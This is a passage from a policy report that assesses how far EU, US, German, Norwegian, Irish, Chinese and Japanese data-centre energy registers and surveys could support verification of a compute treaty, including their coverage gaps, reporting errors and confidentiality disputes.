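The Commission has since rewritten parts of these rules, mainly to give each data centre a public label, like the one on a refrigerator, with grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. It published a first draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), in March 2026, revised it in July, and adopted the final act on 21 September as *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026).

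After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have two months to object before it can enter into force, as The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported on the day the Commission adopted this one. They can reject the act but can't amend it. The two months should have run out around 21 November, unless either institution asked for more time. The act must then appear in the EU's Official Journal, and it enters into force 20 days later. That makes mid-December the earliest realistic date, so the 2024 wording still applies in the first week of December 2026. It is unclear whether the Journal has published the new act yet, so anyone who plans to rely on it should check there first.

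#### What the label makes public

Under the March draft, the label would show the data centre's name, type, operator, location, size category and opening date. It would also show environmental information: the two efficiency grades, the share of renewable energy, the local climate, and whether the site offers services to the grid or is ready to supply its waste heat to others. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) gives the full list. The database would generate the labels automatically, and anyone could look them up online. To allow this, the draft lifted the confidentiality rule for the information on the label but kept it for everything else, including installed power.

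The adopted act still includes the label. According to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, it will show the site's location and size category, and the first labels are due by 15 August 2027. The label will very probably still show the operator's name too, because Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's account of the July draft, lists the main changes since March and does not mention removing the name.

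From August 2027, a foreign government or a group of volunteers should be able to download a list of Europe's larger data centres, with a region and probably a company name for each. This is the most important change for a treaty, because the EU has not published an official list of sites before. Anyone could compare the list with satellite images and a state's compute declaration without asking permission. A hall that appears in the images but in neither the list nor the declaration would be an obvious one to ask about. The label won't show whether a site contains any accelerators.

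The ratings may also bring more operators into the database. Linklaters expects public buyers and providers of green finance to use them, so an operator that wants their business will have a reason to file. The incentive is weakest for a rich AI developer that runs its own building and sells nothing to the state.

#### A vaguer location and no traffic data

The March draft replaced the municipality code with the code for a NUTS 3 region, the smallest class of region in EU statistics. The EU has more than 90,000 municipalities but fewer than 1,200 of these regions. Nothing would change in Frankfurt, because the city is a region by itself. But the region of Norrbotten in northern Sweden, where cheap hydropower attracts data centres, covers 14 municipalities and about a quarter of the country's area.

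The reason is probably that, under the same draft, the database would fill in the local climate figure automatically from the site's location, and the EU publishes that figure by region. The change matters little to a site's own government, which still has the operator's contact details and can ask for the address. It would matter more to a foreign verifier working from the public label, though the site's name will often narrow the search.

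The draft also deleted all four traffic indicators. The European Commission explained that the label would not use them and that parts of the industry had trouble reporting them. A treaty body would lose a rough ceiling on a site's links to other sites, and with it a hint about what the site does. A data centre that uses a lot of power but exchanges little data with the outside is more likely to be training models than streaming films. The loss is small because the figures never covered the interconnect.

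Neither change is among the July revisions that Linklaters describes, so both probably passed into the final act, but this is less certain than the label and worth confirming in the published text. The changes would affect only the database. Annex VII of the directive, which lists what operators must publish under national law, still includes the municipality and yearly data traffic, subject to the protection of business secrets.

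#### Defence sites

Article 12 does not apply to data centres that serve defence and civil protection. The 2024 regulation did not repeat this exemption, but the March draft spelled it out. The exemption covers a data centre that is "used for" a member state's defence and civil protection, or whose services go "exclusively" to that end, wherever in the EU it is. Linklaters confirms that the July draft kept the exemption. The exemption would hold even if the final act had dropped the clause, because a delegated regulation can't override the directive it is based on.

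The exemption's wording can be read in two ways. If "exclusively" applies to the whole phrase, a commercial cloud site that hosts one army database alongside the data of thousands of other customers has to report. If it applies only to the second half, the site's operator might claim that the site is "used for" defence and doesn't have to report. The first reading fits the purpose better, and a treaty office should insist on it. The exemption also covers only the defence of a member state, so a data centre in Germany that works only for the American armed forces doesn't obviously qualify.

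Exempt operators don't have to report anything, not even that a site exists. The Commission therefore can't count the exempt sites, and when a large data centre is missing, the database doesn't show whether its operator is exempt or has failed to report. This gap is acceptable for energy policy because military sites are a small part of total consumption. But a state that wanted to hide a cluster from other treaty members would naturally put it on a military base, so a compute declaration would need its own rule for such sites, such as a count without exact locations. The defence ministry would have to supply the information.

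#### Better data on power, less from colocation sites

Several less prominent amendments would make the power and energy figures more reliable. The European Commission's March annexes widened the separate figure for back-up generators to cover all on-site generation from non-renewable sources. This would help reveal sites that run on their own gas turbines, which a verifier could miss by checking only the grid company's records. According to Linklaters, the July draft moved the measurement of IT energy to the racks. Operators would still report only the total, but they would have readings from much closer to the machines, which treaty inspectors could later ask to see.

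The March draft also gave national authorities until 15 August each year to check the reports from their territory. It provided for automatic checks that warn operators of likely errors, and a new field where operators name any outside certification of their data. These measures are not an audit, though the review clause mentioned certification and auditing as possible later steps.

According to Linklaters, the July draft would let operators join voluntarily if their sites are below 500 kW or have not opened yet. An operator with an unopened site would report the figures it expects after two years of operation. This is the closest the European rules come to the treaty form's field for planned additions, but it covers only new sites, not extra halls at existing ones, and it does not include chip numbers. Volunteers will also tend to be companies with good grades to publicise, so developers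 that want to keep their plans quiet are unlikely to give early notice.

One amendment in the March draft would clearly weaken the reporting. The 2024 regulation let colocation operators that couldn't obtain full server and storage data report on part of their floor space, but only in the first two reporting periods. The draft removed that time limit, so an operator whose tenants refuse to describe their servers could file partial figures indefinitely, as long as it estimates the share of the floor covered. The server capacity indicator is of little use for counting accelerators in its current form, so losing some of that data matters less than the precedent. A future chip inventory would depend on these tenants giving operators much more sensitive information.

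#### Closer to treaty use, but not by much

On balance, the new rules make the database slightly more useful for a treaty. They make data centres easier to find and power figures easier to trust, which matters most when outsiders check declarations. They add no data on accelerators, interconnects or tenants, so a government would be no nearer to completing the treaty form in 2027 than it was in 2024.

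There will be other chances to change the form. The first review of the rating scheme is due by the end of 2028, and Linklaters reports that it may cover indicators of how well the computing equipment performs. Adding these indicators would require drafters to decide how to treat accelerators. An earlier opportunity is the law on minimum performance standards for data centres, which the Commission plans to propose in the second quarter of 2027. Its public consultation is open until 14 December 2026, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

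## What other national registers and energy surveys collect

A compute treaty would have to cover the United States and China, where most of the world's AI chips are, and neither country has an equivalent of the European database. In November 2026 the US government proposed an annual survey of data centres, but it would publish only totals. China's government publishes a national figure for computing capacity, which is closer to what a treaty body needs than anything in the European database, but without a list of sites. Among smaller countries, Germany and Norway register data centres by name but don't ask about chips. Ireland's statisticians use electricity meter readings, so they don't need to ask operators anything.

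### The US pilots

Before 2026, outsiders learned about American data centres' electricity use mainly from what companies chose to publish. No binding energy standards apply specifically to the operation of private data centres, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Operators tell their utility the site's peak demand when they apply for a grid connection. But most large technology companies publish only one electricity total for the whole business, according to Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Amazon's total could include its warehouses and grocery stores. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators of AI data centres, of which only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used.

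On 25 March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, began three voluntary pilot studies. It had identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the area of Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, and it asked each to report on at least one site in the region (EIA, 2026). Companies in Texas and Washington state got a web form, and EIA planned to interview the others in person.

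EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, listed the questions in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 9 April. They cover annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, data-centre type, year of construction, floor area, PUE and "server metrics". EIA also planned questions on cooling and core infrastructure (EIA, 2026). Most of these topics appear on the European form too. The questions on generation would help reveal sites that run on their own gas turbines.

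Server metrics are the only item on the list that might include chips, and EIA has not defined them. Even detailed metrics could miss accelerators. Maksimov notes that the existing efficiency measures for computing equipment are little used and don't yet account for GPUs.

Warren and Senator Josh Hawley had asked for more in their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026): hourly, annual and peak consumption, and a comparison of the energy used by AI servers with that used by general cloud computing. Abbey's reply does not mention the comparison, which would be the most useful energy data for a treaty office that anyone has proposed collecting in the United States. It would distinguish a 100 MW AI site from a 100 MW site full of ordinary servers, which the European database can't do.

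Maksimov would go further and have operators divide AI electricity use between training and inference (using a finished model to answer requests). During training, a site's power draw can jump or fall in less than a second, while demand from inference is steadier and follows users' working hours. Hourly readings are too coarse to show these sudden changes, but they could show whether demand falls at night. That would be only weak evidence of what the site does, because a site with customers on several continents may have no quiet hours.

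The pilots can't serve as a register, because a company with twenty data centres in Texas could report on just one, and EIA put only some of its questions to each site to limit the work. EIA planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by 30 September. Abbey said the results would not be official statistics. The pilots were meant to find out which questions produce good answers before EIA drafted a mandatory national survey.

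### The proposed national survey

The formal notice appeared on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that Form EIA-872 would go to every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking nearly nine hours. It plans to run the survey in 2027 and ask about the previous year, so its data would be about as old as Europe's.

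The notice doesn't list the survey questions or settle whether companies must answer them. They probably will have to, since Abbey promised a mandatory survey and federal law already obliges businesses engaged in "major energy consumption" to give EIA the data it orders. A voluntary survey would be of little use to a treaty. Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*, reported that fewer than a third of companies answered a Texas state agency.

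Design capacity is what a site's builders planned for it to support, regardless of how much equipment is installed. A new hall designed for 5 MW of computers would therefore have to file even if it contained only 300 kW. The same hall would be below the European threshold, which depends on installed equipment. A treaty office could use design capacity to identify where a large cluster could go, but not to determine whether one is there.

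The survey covers dedicated buildings and separate data centre areas within other buildings. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling must also report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the US legal press. If EIA accepts one return for a whole campus, an inspector would have the same difficulty as with the European database's groups of structures.

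The larger obstacle is confidentiality. EIA would collect data on individual sites but publish only aggregates, under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. This makes Form EIA-872 a statistical survey, even though its respondents, threshold and yearly schedule resemble those of an energy registry. By contrast, EIA publishes the name, location and capacity of nearly every US power plant of 1 MW or more. Hawley and Warren recommended making the data centre answers public too.

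EIA has reason to be cautious about adding a question on chips. In early 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners without the usual public comment period. A mining company and a trade group sued, and EIA stopped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. A chip question added in a hurry could meet the same resistance. Comments on Form EIA-872 are open until 26 January 2027, so anyone who wants such a question can propose it through the ordinary process. The answers would produce a national count of accelerators, which would be valuable for checking a US declaration even if EIA never released figures for individual sites.

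### What US utilities will report

Utilities may be a better source of named sites than EIA. On 1 December Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a broad energy infrastructure law that also affects how data centres obtain and pay for power (Vincent, 2026, *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*). 商傳媒 reports that one clause requires EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, which utilities file every year to report their electricity sales and prices. The form's value to a treaty will depend on whether the revised version has a line for each site or only a total for each utility.

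The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity markets, has also approved a proposal under which utilities report customers with loads of 50 MW or more to a large-load register. The requirement applies in PJM, the grid that serves Northern Virginia and all or part of 13 states. At roughly 1 kW per H100-equivalent, a 50 MW site full of accelerators would hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents.

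Of all the American records, this register looks the most useful for a treaty. The utility does the reporting, so an operator can't avoid it by ignoring a questionnaire, and the reports cover particular customers. However, steelworks and chemical plants can also draw 50 MW, so a treaty office would have to pick out the data centres. The register would also miss some of the largest AI sites, including those in Texas and around Memphis, because they are on other grids.

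Grid reliability standards may become another source of data. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes technical standards for the grid, is concerned about blackouts and has proposed standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. In Virginia, a voltage disturbance made 60 data centres switch to their own generators at once, and grid operators had to cut power generation quickly to keep the grid stable. Maksimov wants large loads to register under such standards and to submit detailed models and real-time consumption data. These records would reveal far more about a site's activity than a yearly energy total, and data-centre operators would presumably resist sharing them with foreign inspectors.

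### Germany's lower threshold

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 implements the EU directive's reporting duty and extends it to smaller sites. Operators must report by 31 March each year on any data centre with a non-redundant connected load of at least 300 kW. This load is the power the site's supply can deliver, excluding duplicate back-up lines. It covers cooling as well as computers, so a site at the threshold with a PUE of 1.3 would have about 230 kW for computing equipment, which is less than half the European minimum and enough for about 230 H100-equivalents.

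The resulting energy register has a record for each named site. Operators identify themselves and report the data centre's location, connected load and electricity use, along with figures on waste heat and renewable energy. They don't report accelerators or interconnects. The act also places energy management duties on "operators of information technology", a category that can include tenants in a colocation data centre. German law therefore already treats some tenants as responsible for their own equipment, even though the register is organised by site.

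The Federal Office for Energy Efficiency runs the register. It is part of the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, which also collects German companies' declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Staff at the parent office therefore already turn confidential company returns into declarations to a treaty body, and a government that wanted to add AI chips could use that expertise.

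The lower threshold may not last. The coalition promised in its 2025 agreement to cut the act back to what EU law requires, which would probably mean a threshold of 500 kW. Anyone who plans to use data from the smaller sites would need to check the act's current text first.

### Norway's register of operators

Norway treated data centres as a security matter. Its Electronic Communications Act, in force since January 2025, requires operators to register with the Norwegian Communications Authority if they subscribe to more than 0.5 MW of electrical power. The government wanted to know who owned and ran the country's data centres and what services they provided, partly because it hoped to discourage cryptocurrency mining.

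Those questions are closer than most on an energy form to what a treaty declaration would need to cover. A description of services could show that a site rents out AI computing, which neither the German register nor the European database would reveal. But a registration is mainly a directory entry. It doesn't include the number of accelerators, and a company that fills an existing hall with new chips may have no reason to change its description. Norway could quickly tell a treaty body which companies to contact, but would then have to ask them for everything else.

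### Ireland's meters and EU statistics

Ireland's Central Statistics Office identifies the electricity meters that belong to data centres and adds up their readings, which come from the network company. Operators don't fill in a survey, so they can't skip or misunderstand a question. In 2024 Irish data centres used 6,969 GWh, an average draw of about 790 MW. That was 22% of the country's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015.

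The method misses computer rooms that share a meter with an office block or hospital, as well as electricity that sites generate themselves. It also can't separate accelerators from other equipment or show which tenant on a shared meter used the power. The office holds the readings for statistical purposes, so the government can't simply use them to identify large sites.

The total would still be a useful check on a declaration. Like the EU's published totals, it could show that a declared figure was too high, but not that it was too low.

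EU energy statistics offer the same kind of check for other member states. Regulation 1099/2008 requires governments to send yearly energy figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and the regulation's annexes now include a category for data centres. Each government supplies a national total that does not identify individual sites or companies. Governments may use surveys, administrative records or estimates to produce these totals, so their quality may differ between countries.

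### China counts operations per second

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes the country's computing capacity in exaFLOPS (10^18 operations per second). Its separate figure for AI capacity, which it calls intelligent computing, was 788 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision in mid-2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s.

This number is much closer to a compute declaration than any figure in kilowatts, but a treaty office would need to read the footnotes. It is nearly nine times the official figure for intelligent computing six months earlier, which was 90 exaFLOPS at the end of 2024, but much of the increase came from a change in the precision used. The earlier figure used 32-bit precision, at which AI chips are far slower, so the same machines produced a much smaller total. A treaty that accepted totals in operations per second would have to specify the precision, or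 a state could greatly raise or lower its declared capacity without changing its hardware.

The ministry also publishes the number of standard racks in use, counting each as 2.5 kW. In mid-2025 it reported 10.85 million racks, or about 27 GW of equipment. That total covers all kinds of data centres, so dividing the AI figure by it would not give a meaningful computing speed per kilowatt.

The totals don't show which chips supply the capacity or where they are. That may suit the Chinese government, because a list of chip models would reveal how many restricted American chips had reached China and how far Chinese chips had replaced them. The ministry must get its figures from companies or local authorities, so more detailed records presumably exist. Outsiders can't tell how complete those records are or whether they identify individual clusters.

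China's Energy Conservation Law provides a separate way to identify organisations by name. Any organisation that uses the equivalent of at least 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year must report its energy use to the authorities annually. At the usual Chinese conversion rate for electricity, this is about 81 GWh, or an average draw of 9.3 MW. The authorities should therefore have an energy record for the operator of any large AI site, and a Chinese treaty office could compare these records with the ministry's computing figures.

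### Japan's company reports

Japan's energy conservation law works in a similar way at a much lower threshold. Companies that use energy equivalent to at least 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil a year must report to the government. For a company that uses only electricity, this is roughly 6 to 7 GWh, an average draw of about 700 kW. Since 2022 the data centre industry has had its own efficiency benchmark under the law, based on PUE.

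The threshold applies to a company's total consumption, so a business with five small data centres can fall under the duty even if none of them would reach it alone. This is helpful for a treaty that counts a company's chips across sites. The law is less convenient for listing data centres because it also covers factories and offices. The PUE benchmark provides no information about accelerators.

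### Different records, one treaty

The table compares the schemes on the five essential fields of a treaty declaration. "Owner and operator" refers to the data centre's owner and operator, because none of these schemes is designed to identify who owns the accelerators.

| Scheme | Legal form and status | Threshold | Unit | Location | Accelerators and interconnect | Owner and operator | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
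| US Form EIA-872 | Statistical survey; proposed | 1 MW IT design capacity | Site or campus | Held for statistics | Questions not yet published | Held for statistics | Previous year |
| PJM large-load register | Utility reports; approved | 50 MW load | Customer | Probably | No sign of either | Customer's name, probably | Not yet clear |
| Germany | Energy registry; in force | 300 kW connected load | Site | Yes | No | Yes | Previous year |
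| Norway | Register of operators; in force | 0.5 MW subscribed power | Operator | Yes | No | Yes | Date of registration |
| Ireland | Meter statistics; in force | No fixed minimum | Meter | Held for statistics | No | Held for statistics | Period of the readings |
| EU energy statistics | National totals; in force | None | Country | No | No | No | Previous year |
| China, computing capacity | Ministry totals; in force | None published | Country | Not published | AI total in operations per second; no models or interconnects | Not published | Date of the total |
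| China, energy use | Energy reports; in force | About 81 GWh a year | Organisation | Held by authorities | No | Held by authorities | Previous year |
| Japan | Energy reports; in force | About 6–7 GWh a year | Company | Held by government | No | Held by government | Previous year |

A treaty has to define its own threshold in accelerators and leave each government to find the sites that exceed it, because national records use different thresholds and can miss sites with many accelerators. For example, a building might have a 900 kW grid connection, be designed for 700 kW of computers, and now contain 450 kW of them. Its operator would have to report it in Germany and register it in Norway, but it would be too small for the European database and the proposed American survey. If those computers were accelerators, the building could hold about 450 H100-equivalents, many times the threshold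 of 16 in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

These differences would also affect the negotiations. China could declare a national computing total on the first day and present it as full cooperation, while a European government could offer a list of buildings with no information about their chips. The two declarations would have hardly any fields in common, so neither side could tell whether the other had disclosed as much. Europe is about to make its larger data centres easier to find through public labels, while the United States plans to keep its survey returns confidential. Governments that already publish more will reasonably ask the others to match them before adding chip counts of their own.

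A first exchange could concentrate on sites of 50 MW or more. China should have energy reports from the operators of its sites, the European database should include civilian sites, and the PJM register will cover part of the United States. The US government would have to ask utilities on the other grids for the rest. Sites of this size are well above the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite surveillance reliable, so each side could use it to look for omissions. This exchange would leave out many clusters that a strict treaty would cover, but it would give the parties a comparable list years before they could agree on a common reporting system.

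Governments would still need a common date for the count, because a German report filed in March 2027 covers 2026, while a Chinese computing total might be for mid-2027. Each government could ask the operators on its list how many accelerators they had on one agreed day.

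## How complete and accurate the reported data are

The first round of reports covered 2023 and was due on 15 September 2024. By June 2025, 770 data centres had reported. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres, which gives a reporting rate of 35%. The data centres that did not report appear to include many of the largest.

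### Who reported in the first round

The rate varied greatly between countries. The last column shows reported energy divided by reported power, as a quick check that the two figures are consistent.

| Country | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share | Installed IT power (MW) | Total energy (GWh) | GWh per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 947 | 4,609 | 4.9 |
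| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 1,311 | 2,417 | 1.8 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 103 | 575 | 5.6 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 101 | 604 | 6.0 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 316 | 1,412 | 4.5 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 92 | 350 | 3.8 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 114 | 636 | 5.6 |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 3,739 | 14,088 | 3.8 |

Cyprus, Czechia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia supplied no data. Estonia sent ranges instead of exact figures for three sites, and the consultants excluded those ranges. These six countries have an estimated 173 data centres in total.

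Much of this happened because the reporting scheme was new. Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, wrote that most countries had still not finished the first round at the end of January 2025. Three had not appointed the official who gives operators access to the database, so operators there could not file. Some companies that run data centres for their own use seem to have thought that the first deadline had moved to May 2025. Operators also had little to fear if they didn't report, because only six countries had passed national laws on the reporting, and only the German and Dutch laws included penalties. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a fossil-free internet, wrote in its commentary *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for anyone who hadn't reported.

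Better administration won't fix everything, though. Dietrich also reports that several of the largest cloud companies refused to file and told their landlords not to report any building where they were the only tenant. A large AI site leased to one developer is a building of this kind.

### Why the 35% is only a rough figure

No government could tell the consultants how many data centres it had. They relied mainly on Data Center Map, a commercial directory in which operators list themselves voluntarily, and added figures from national industry associations. Such directories help customers find space, so this one is likely to miss data centres that companies run for themselves. It also lists sites below 500 kW, most of which have no duty to report.

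The count of reports has a similar problem, because only 608 of the 770 sites were recorded as above 500 kW. Some of the others were smaller sites that reported voluntarily or under Germany's lower threshold, and some left the power field blank. Dividing 608 by the estimated 2,199 sites gives a reporting rate of 28%. But if half of those 2,199 sites were too small to be required to report, the true rate would be about 55%. The consultants found no source that could establish how many were too small.

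The reporting rate also depends on which directory is used to count data centres. The consultants' main table lists 456 in Germany, while another table in the same study lists 529, a figure from the directory Cloudscene. Germany's rate is 73% on the first count and 63% on the second. *Data centres* (Fabbri, 2026) gives a newer EU total of almost 2,800 sites in 505 cities, but some of those opened after 2023, so it would be wrong to compare that total with the first round's reports.

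### The later rounds

The clearest figures for the second round, which covered 2024, come from the Netherlands. The Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) counted 104 published Dutch reports, 24 more than the year before. (Uptime certifies data centres and has about 100 member companies.) Estimates of the number of Dutch sites ranged from 184 to 289, so the reporting rate was between 36% and 57%.

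A later EU total of 776 sites and 6.4 GW could be an update of the first round or the result of the second. Late first-round forms were still arriving in June 2025, but six extra sites could hardly add 2.7 GW, so an update would also have required the Commission to correct some power figures or treat suspect entries differently. If the total belongs to the second round, the number of sites barely rose even though the Netherlands alone added about 20. That would fit the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), which found that confidentiality concerns had compromised the second round. The second round seems slightly more likely, but the evidence is thin, so anyone using the total should first check its year on the Commission's public dashboard.

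The third round was due in May 2026 and covers 2025. The Commission took ten months to publish its analysis of the first round, so EU totals for the third may not appear until 2027.

### Errors in the forms

In the first round, the EU database had no automatic checks, so an operator could enter watts where the form asked for kilowatts and get no warning. The consultants looked for such mistakes afterwards. Their most useful test was to divide a site's yearly energy by its installed power, which gives the hours the equipment would need to run at full power to use that much energy. For a site with 10 MW of equipment that uses 61.3 GWh, the result is 6,130 hours, which is plausible because a year has 8,760. If the operator had entered the power in watts, the result would be about six hours.

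This test flagged 183 sites, many with results below 50 hours or above the 8,760 hours in a year. Another 80 flags were for power density, including one for an implausibly low 0.0048 kW per square metre. The consultants judged 76.8% of sites reliable overall. That looks generous, because they counted only 151 sites as potentially unreliable, although more than that had failed the first test alone.

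Some of these errors affected the published results. The European Commission study gives an average installed power of 17,075 kW per site. Operators reported this figure for about 94% of the 770 sites, so the average implies a total of more than 12,000 MW, over three times the 3,739 MW that the study reports elsewhere. The implied total also exceeds the 10,539 MW that the European Data Centre Association, an industry body, gives for all of Europe in 2023 (DCNN, *EUDCA publishes its new 2026 report*). Presumably the consultants removed the worst entries before calculating the total but not before calculating the average.

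Even the lower total looks too high, because France's reported capacity is large for its energy use. French sites reported 1.8 GWh for each megawatt installed, compared with 4.8 GWh in the rest of the EU. At that higher rate, France's energy use would correspond to about 500 MW instead of the reported 1,311 MW. New or half-empty sites might explain part of the difference, but a few wrong entries are a more likely cause. If so, they inflate the EU total by up to 800 MW.

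The energy figures are much more consistent than the power figures. Multiplying the average energy use by the number of sites that reported it gives 14.8 TWh, close to the published total of 14.1 TWh. An analyst who has to choose between a site's power and energy figures should usually trust the energy figure and ask the operator about the power figure.

Blank fields were a smaller problem in the first round, at least for the figures that matter here. About 97% of sites gave their total energy use, and 96% gave the energy used by their computing equipment. These shares include wrong answers, because the consultants counted almost any entry as valid at that stage.

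The published Dutch forms contained other kinds of mistakes. The Uptime Institute found that Microsoft and Google had left parts of their forms blank or filled them in wrongly for data centres that they own and operate, so uncooperative tenants could not explain the errors. Another operator had combined nine data centres into one report, which would leave a treaty inspector with a single record for nine sites.

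Corrections can also be hard to trace because some national systems keep no full history of changes. An inspector who noticed that a site's reported capacity had fallen from 40 MW to 14 MW might not be able to find out who changed the figure or when.

The automatic warnings in the Commission's new rules should catch many of the unit errors, but not wrong numbers that look plausible or sites that never file a report.

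### The Dutch publication

Outsiders could find these mistakes only because the Netherlands had put every site's 2024 form online, as Dutch law requires. Operators had understood that their data would stay confidential, and the Commission repeated in an email of 2 February 2025 that its database was secure. That was true, but the database's security did not prevent publication under national law.

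Operators elsewhere feared that their own governments would do the same. Dietrich links this concern about confidentiality to the large cloud companies' refusal to report. A site's power and energy figures can show competitors how much spare capacity the site has and how quickly it is growing. Uptime wanted every country to keep the forms confidential, or at least to remove the operator's name and the location before publishing them, but conceded that some operators would object even to publication without those details.

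The first argument for openness is that the directive itself makes publication the rule and trade secrets the exception. The Green Web Foundation argues that Europe can't plan for its climate targets without knowing what the sector uses, and that fuller disclosure would better inform debate. *Data Centre Silence* (2026), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, accuses EU leaders of favouring big technology companies over the public's right to know, and describes a legal challenge seeking disclosure. The Dutch forms also give a practical reason to publish, since neither the operator nor the authorities had corrected the nine-site report before it went online.

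The damage from publication is hard to estimate. The claim that it made operators more reluctant comes from an organisation whose members include operators, and the number of Dutch reports rose the following year. But 27% of the Dutch sites in that second round gave no energy figures, and those sites had 48% of the reported floor space. On average, they were about two and a half times as large as the sites that gave them. Large operators may have been reacting to publication, or they may have left the energy fields blank from the start.

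A treaty declaration could avoid part of this conflict because it would go to a treaty body rather than the public. But it would still need to include names and locations to serve its purpose. Because one authority's promise of confidentiality didn't bind another, operators will also want to know what every government that receives the data may publish.

### Coverage by capacity

A register with many missing sites can't show that a state has declared everything. For a treaty that covers only large clusters, though, a register could be useful even if it missed hundreds of smaller sites, as long as it included every site above 10 MW. The first reporting round contained only 55 sites of that size, but they probably held about half of the reported capacity.

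The available figures don't suggest that the European database is in that position. The 3,739 MW it records is 35% of the industry association's figure for 2023, the same as its share of sites. Both capacity figures are uncertain. The association's total appears to include the United Kingdom, which makes coverage look too low, while the suspicious French figures in the database make it look too high.

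Reporting appears less complete when measured by energy. *EED Aligned Data Centre Footprint EU-27 countries, 2024* estimates that all data centres in the EU used 57.9 TWh in 2024. The 14.1 TWh reported in the first round is 24% of that, or about 27% if consumption grew by a tenth between the two years. The undated total of 6.4 GW would suggest more complete reporting if correct, since it is roughly half of what the industry figures imply for Europe in 2024. But without a matching energy total, we can't rule out another batch of unit errors.

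The best check is Ireland's meter statistics, which show that data centres used 6,969 GWh in 2024. The 18 sites that reported for 2023 used 1,412 GWh, and one year's growth explains at most a small part of the difference. If the 105 other sites in the consultants' estimate used the missing energy, they drew about 6 MW each on average. The Irish sites that did report drew about half of their installed power. At the same ratio, the average missing site would have 10 MW or more installed, so the missing sites are not mainly small ones.

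The Dutch figures also seem incomplete. The first round of reporting recorded only one site above 10 MW in the Netherlands, although Microsoft and Google run their own data centres there.

### How an authority can find missing sites

To test its register, an authority needs a second list that doesn't depend on operators filling in the same form. The best place to start is the electricity network companies, which know the address, customer and permitted load of every large connection. An official can ask them for all connections above 5 MW, cross off the factories, hospitals and railways, look for the rest in the register, and write to or visit any address that isn't there. This should find almost every large data centre that runs on grid power. Like Ireland's meter statistics, it misses sites that generate their own electricity and computer rooms that share a connection with another business.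 Permitted load can also exceed actual use for years while a site fills up, so the authority needs meter readings as well.

**Permits** help with sites that have their own generators. EU law requires an industrial emissions permit when a site's fuel-burning equipment has a total heat input of 50 MW or more. Diesel generators that are 40% efficient reach this threshold at about 20 MW of back-up power. Ireland's environment agency has licensed several data centres on this basis, and its files name the company and describe the site. Building permits can reveal a project earlier, but the applicant may be a shell company and the developer may never finish the building.

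Permit files can also be incomplete. In 2025, the AI company xAI had applied for permits for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs published by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a US legal charity, showed 35 turbines there.

Satellite images can reveal new buildings, substations and rows of cooling units without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI has used them, together with permits and company announcements, to map very large AI data centres. Its researchers estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside, because the computers can't use more power than the coolers can remove as heat. Spare coolers can make the estimate too high, and the images don't show which chips are inside or who owns them. The method works best on purpose-built sites, and a few thousand accelerators in an old warehouse or a city office block could easily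 escape notice. Epoch covers only very large sites, so a site's absence from its map isn't evidence that the site doesn't exist.

**Chip import records** provide a check on the national total. Suppose customs and sales records show that 200,000 H100-equivalents have entered a country, and that running them takes about 200 MW. If all the registered sites that could contain accelerators have a combined capacity of 120 MW, chips needing at least 80 MW are in unregistered sites, are in storage or have been re-exported. The records rarely show which, because accelerators often arrive inside servers under broad customs categories, goods move between EU countries without customs checks, and buyers can resell the chips. An authority would need sales records from manufacturers and distributors to trace the chips to a building.

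With two lists, the authority can also estimate how many sites are on neither. Suppose the register contains 50 large sites, the network companies' list contains 60, and 40 are on both. The register then includes 40 of the 60 sites on the network companies' list, or two-thirds. If it also includes two-thirds of all large sites, there are 75 in total. The two lists together contain 70, so about five are on neither.

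This calculation assumes that being on one list makes a site no more or less likely to be on the other. That is roughly reasonable when operators forgot to file or misunderstood the rules, but not when a government is hiding a cluster, because it would keep the site off both lists. The method can therefore estimate how many sites were omitted by mistake, but a treaty would need inspections and intelligence to detect deliberate concealment.

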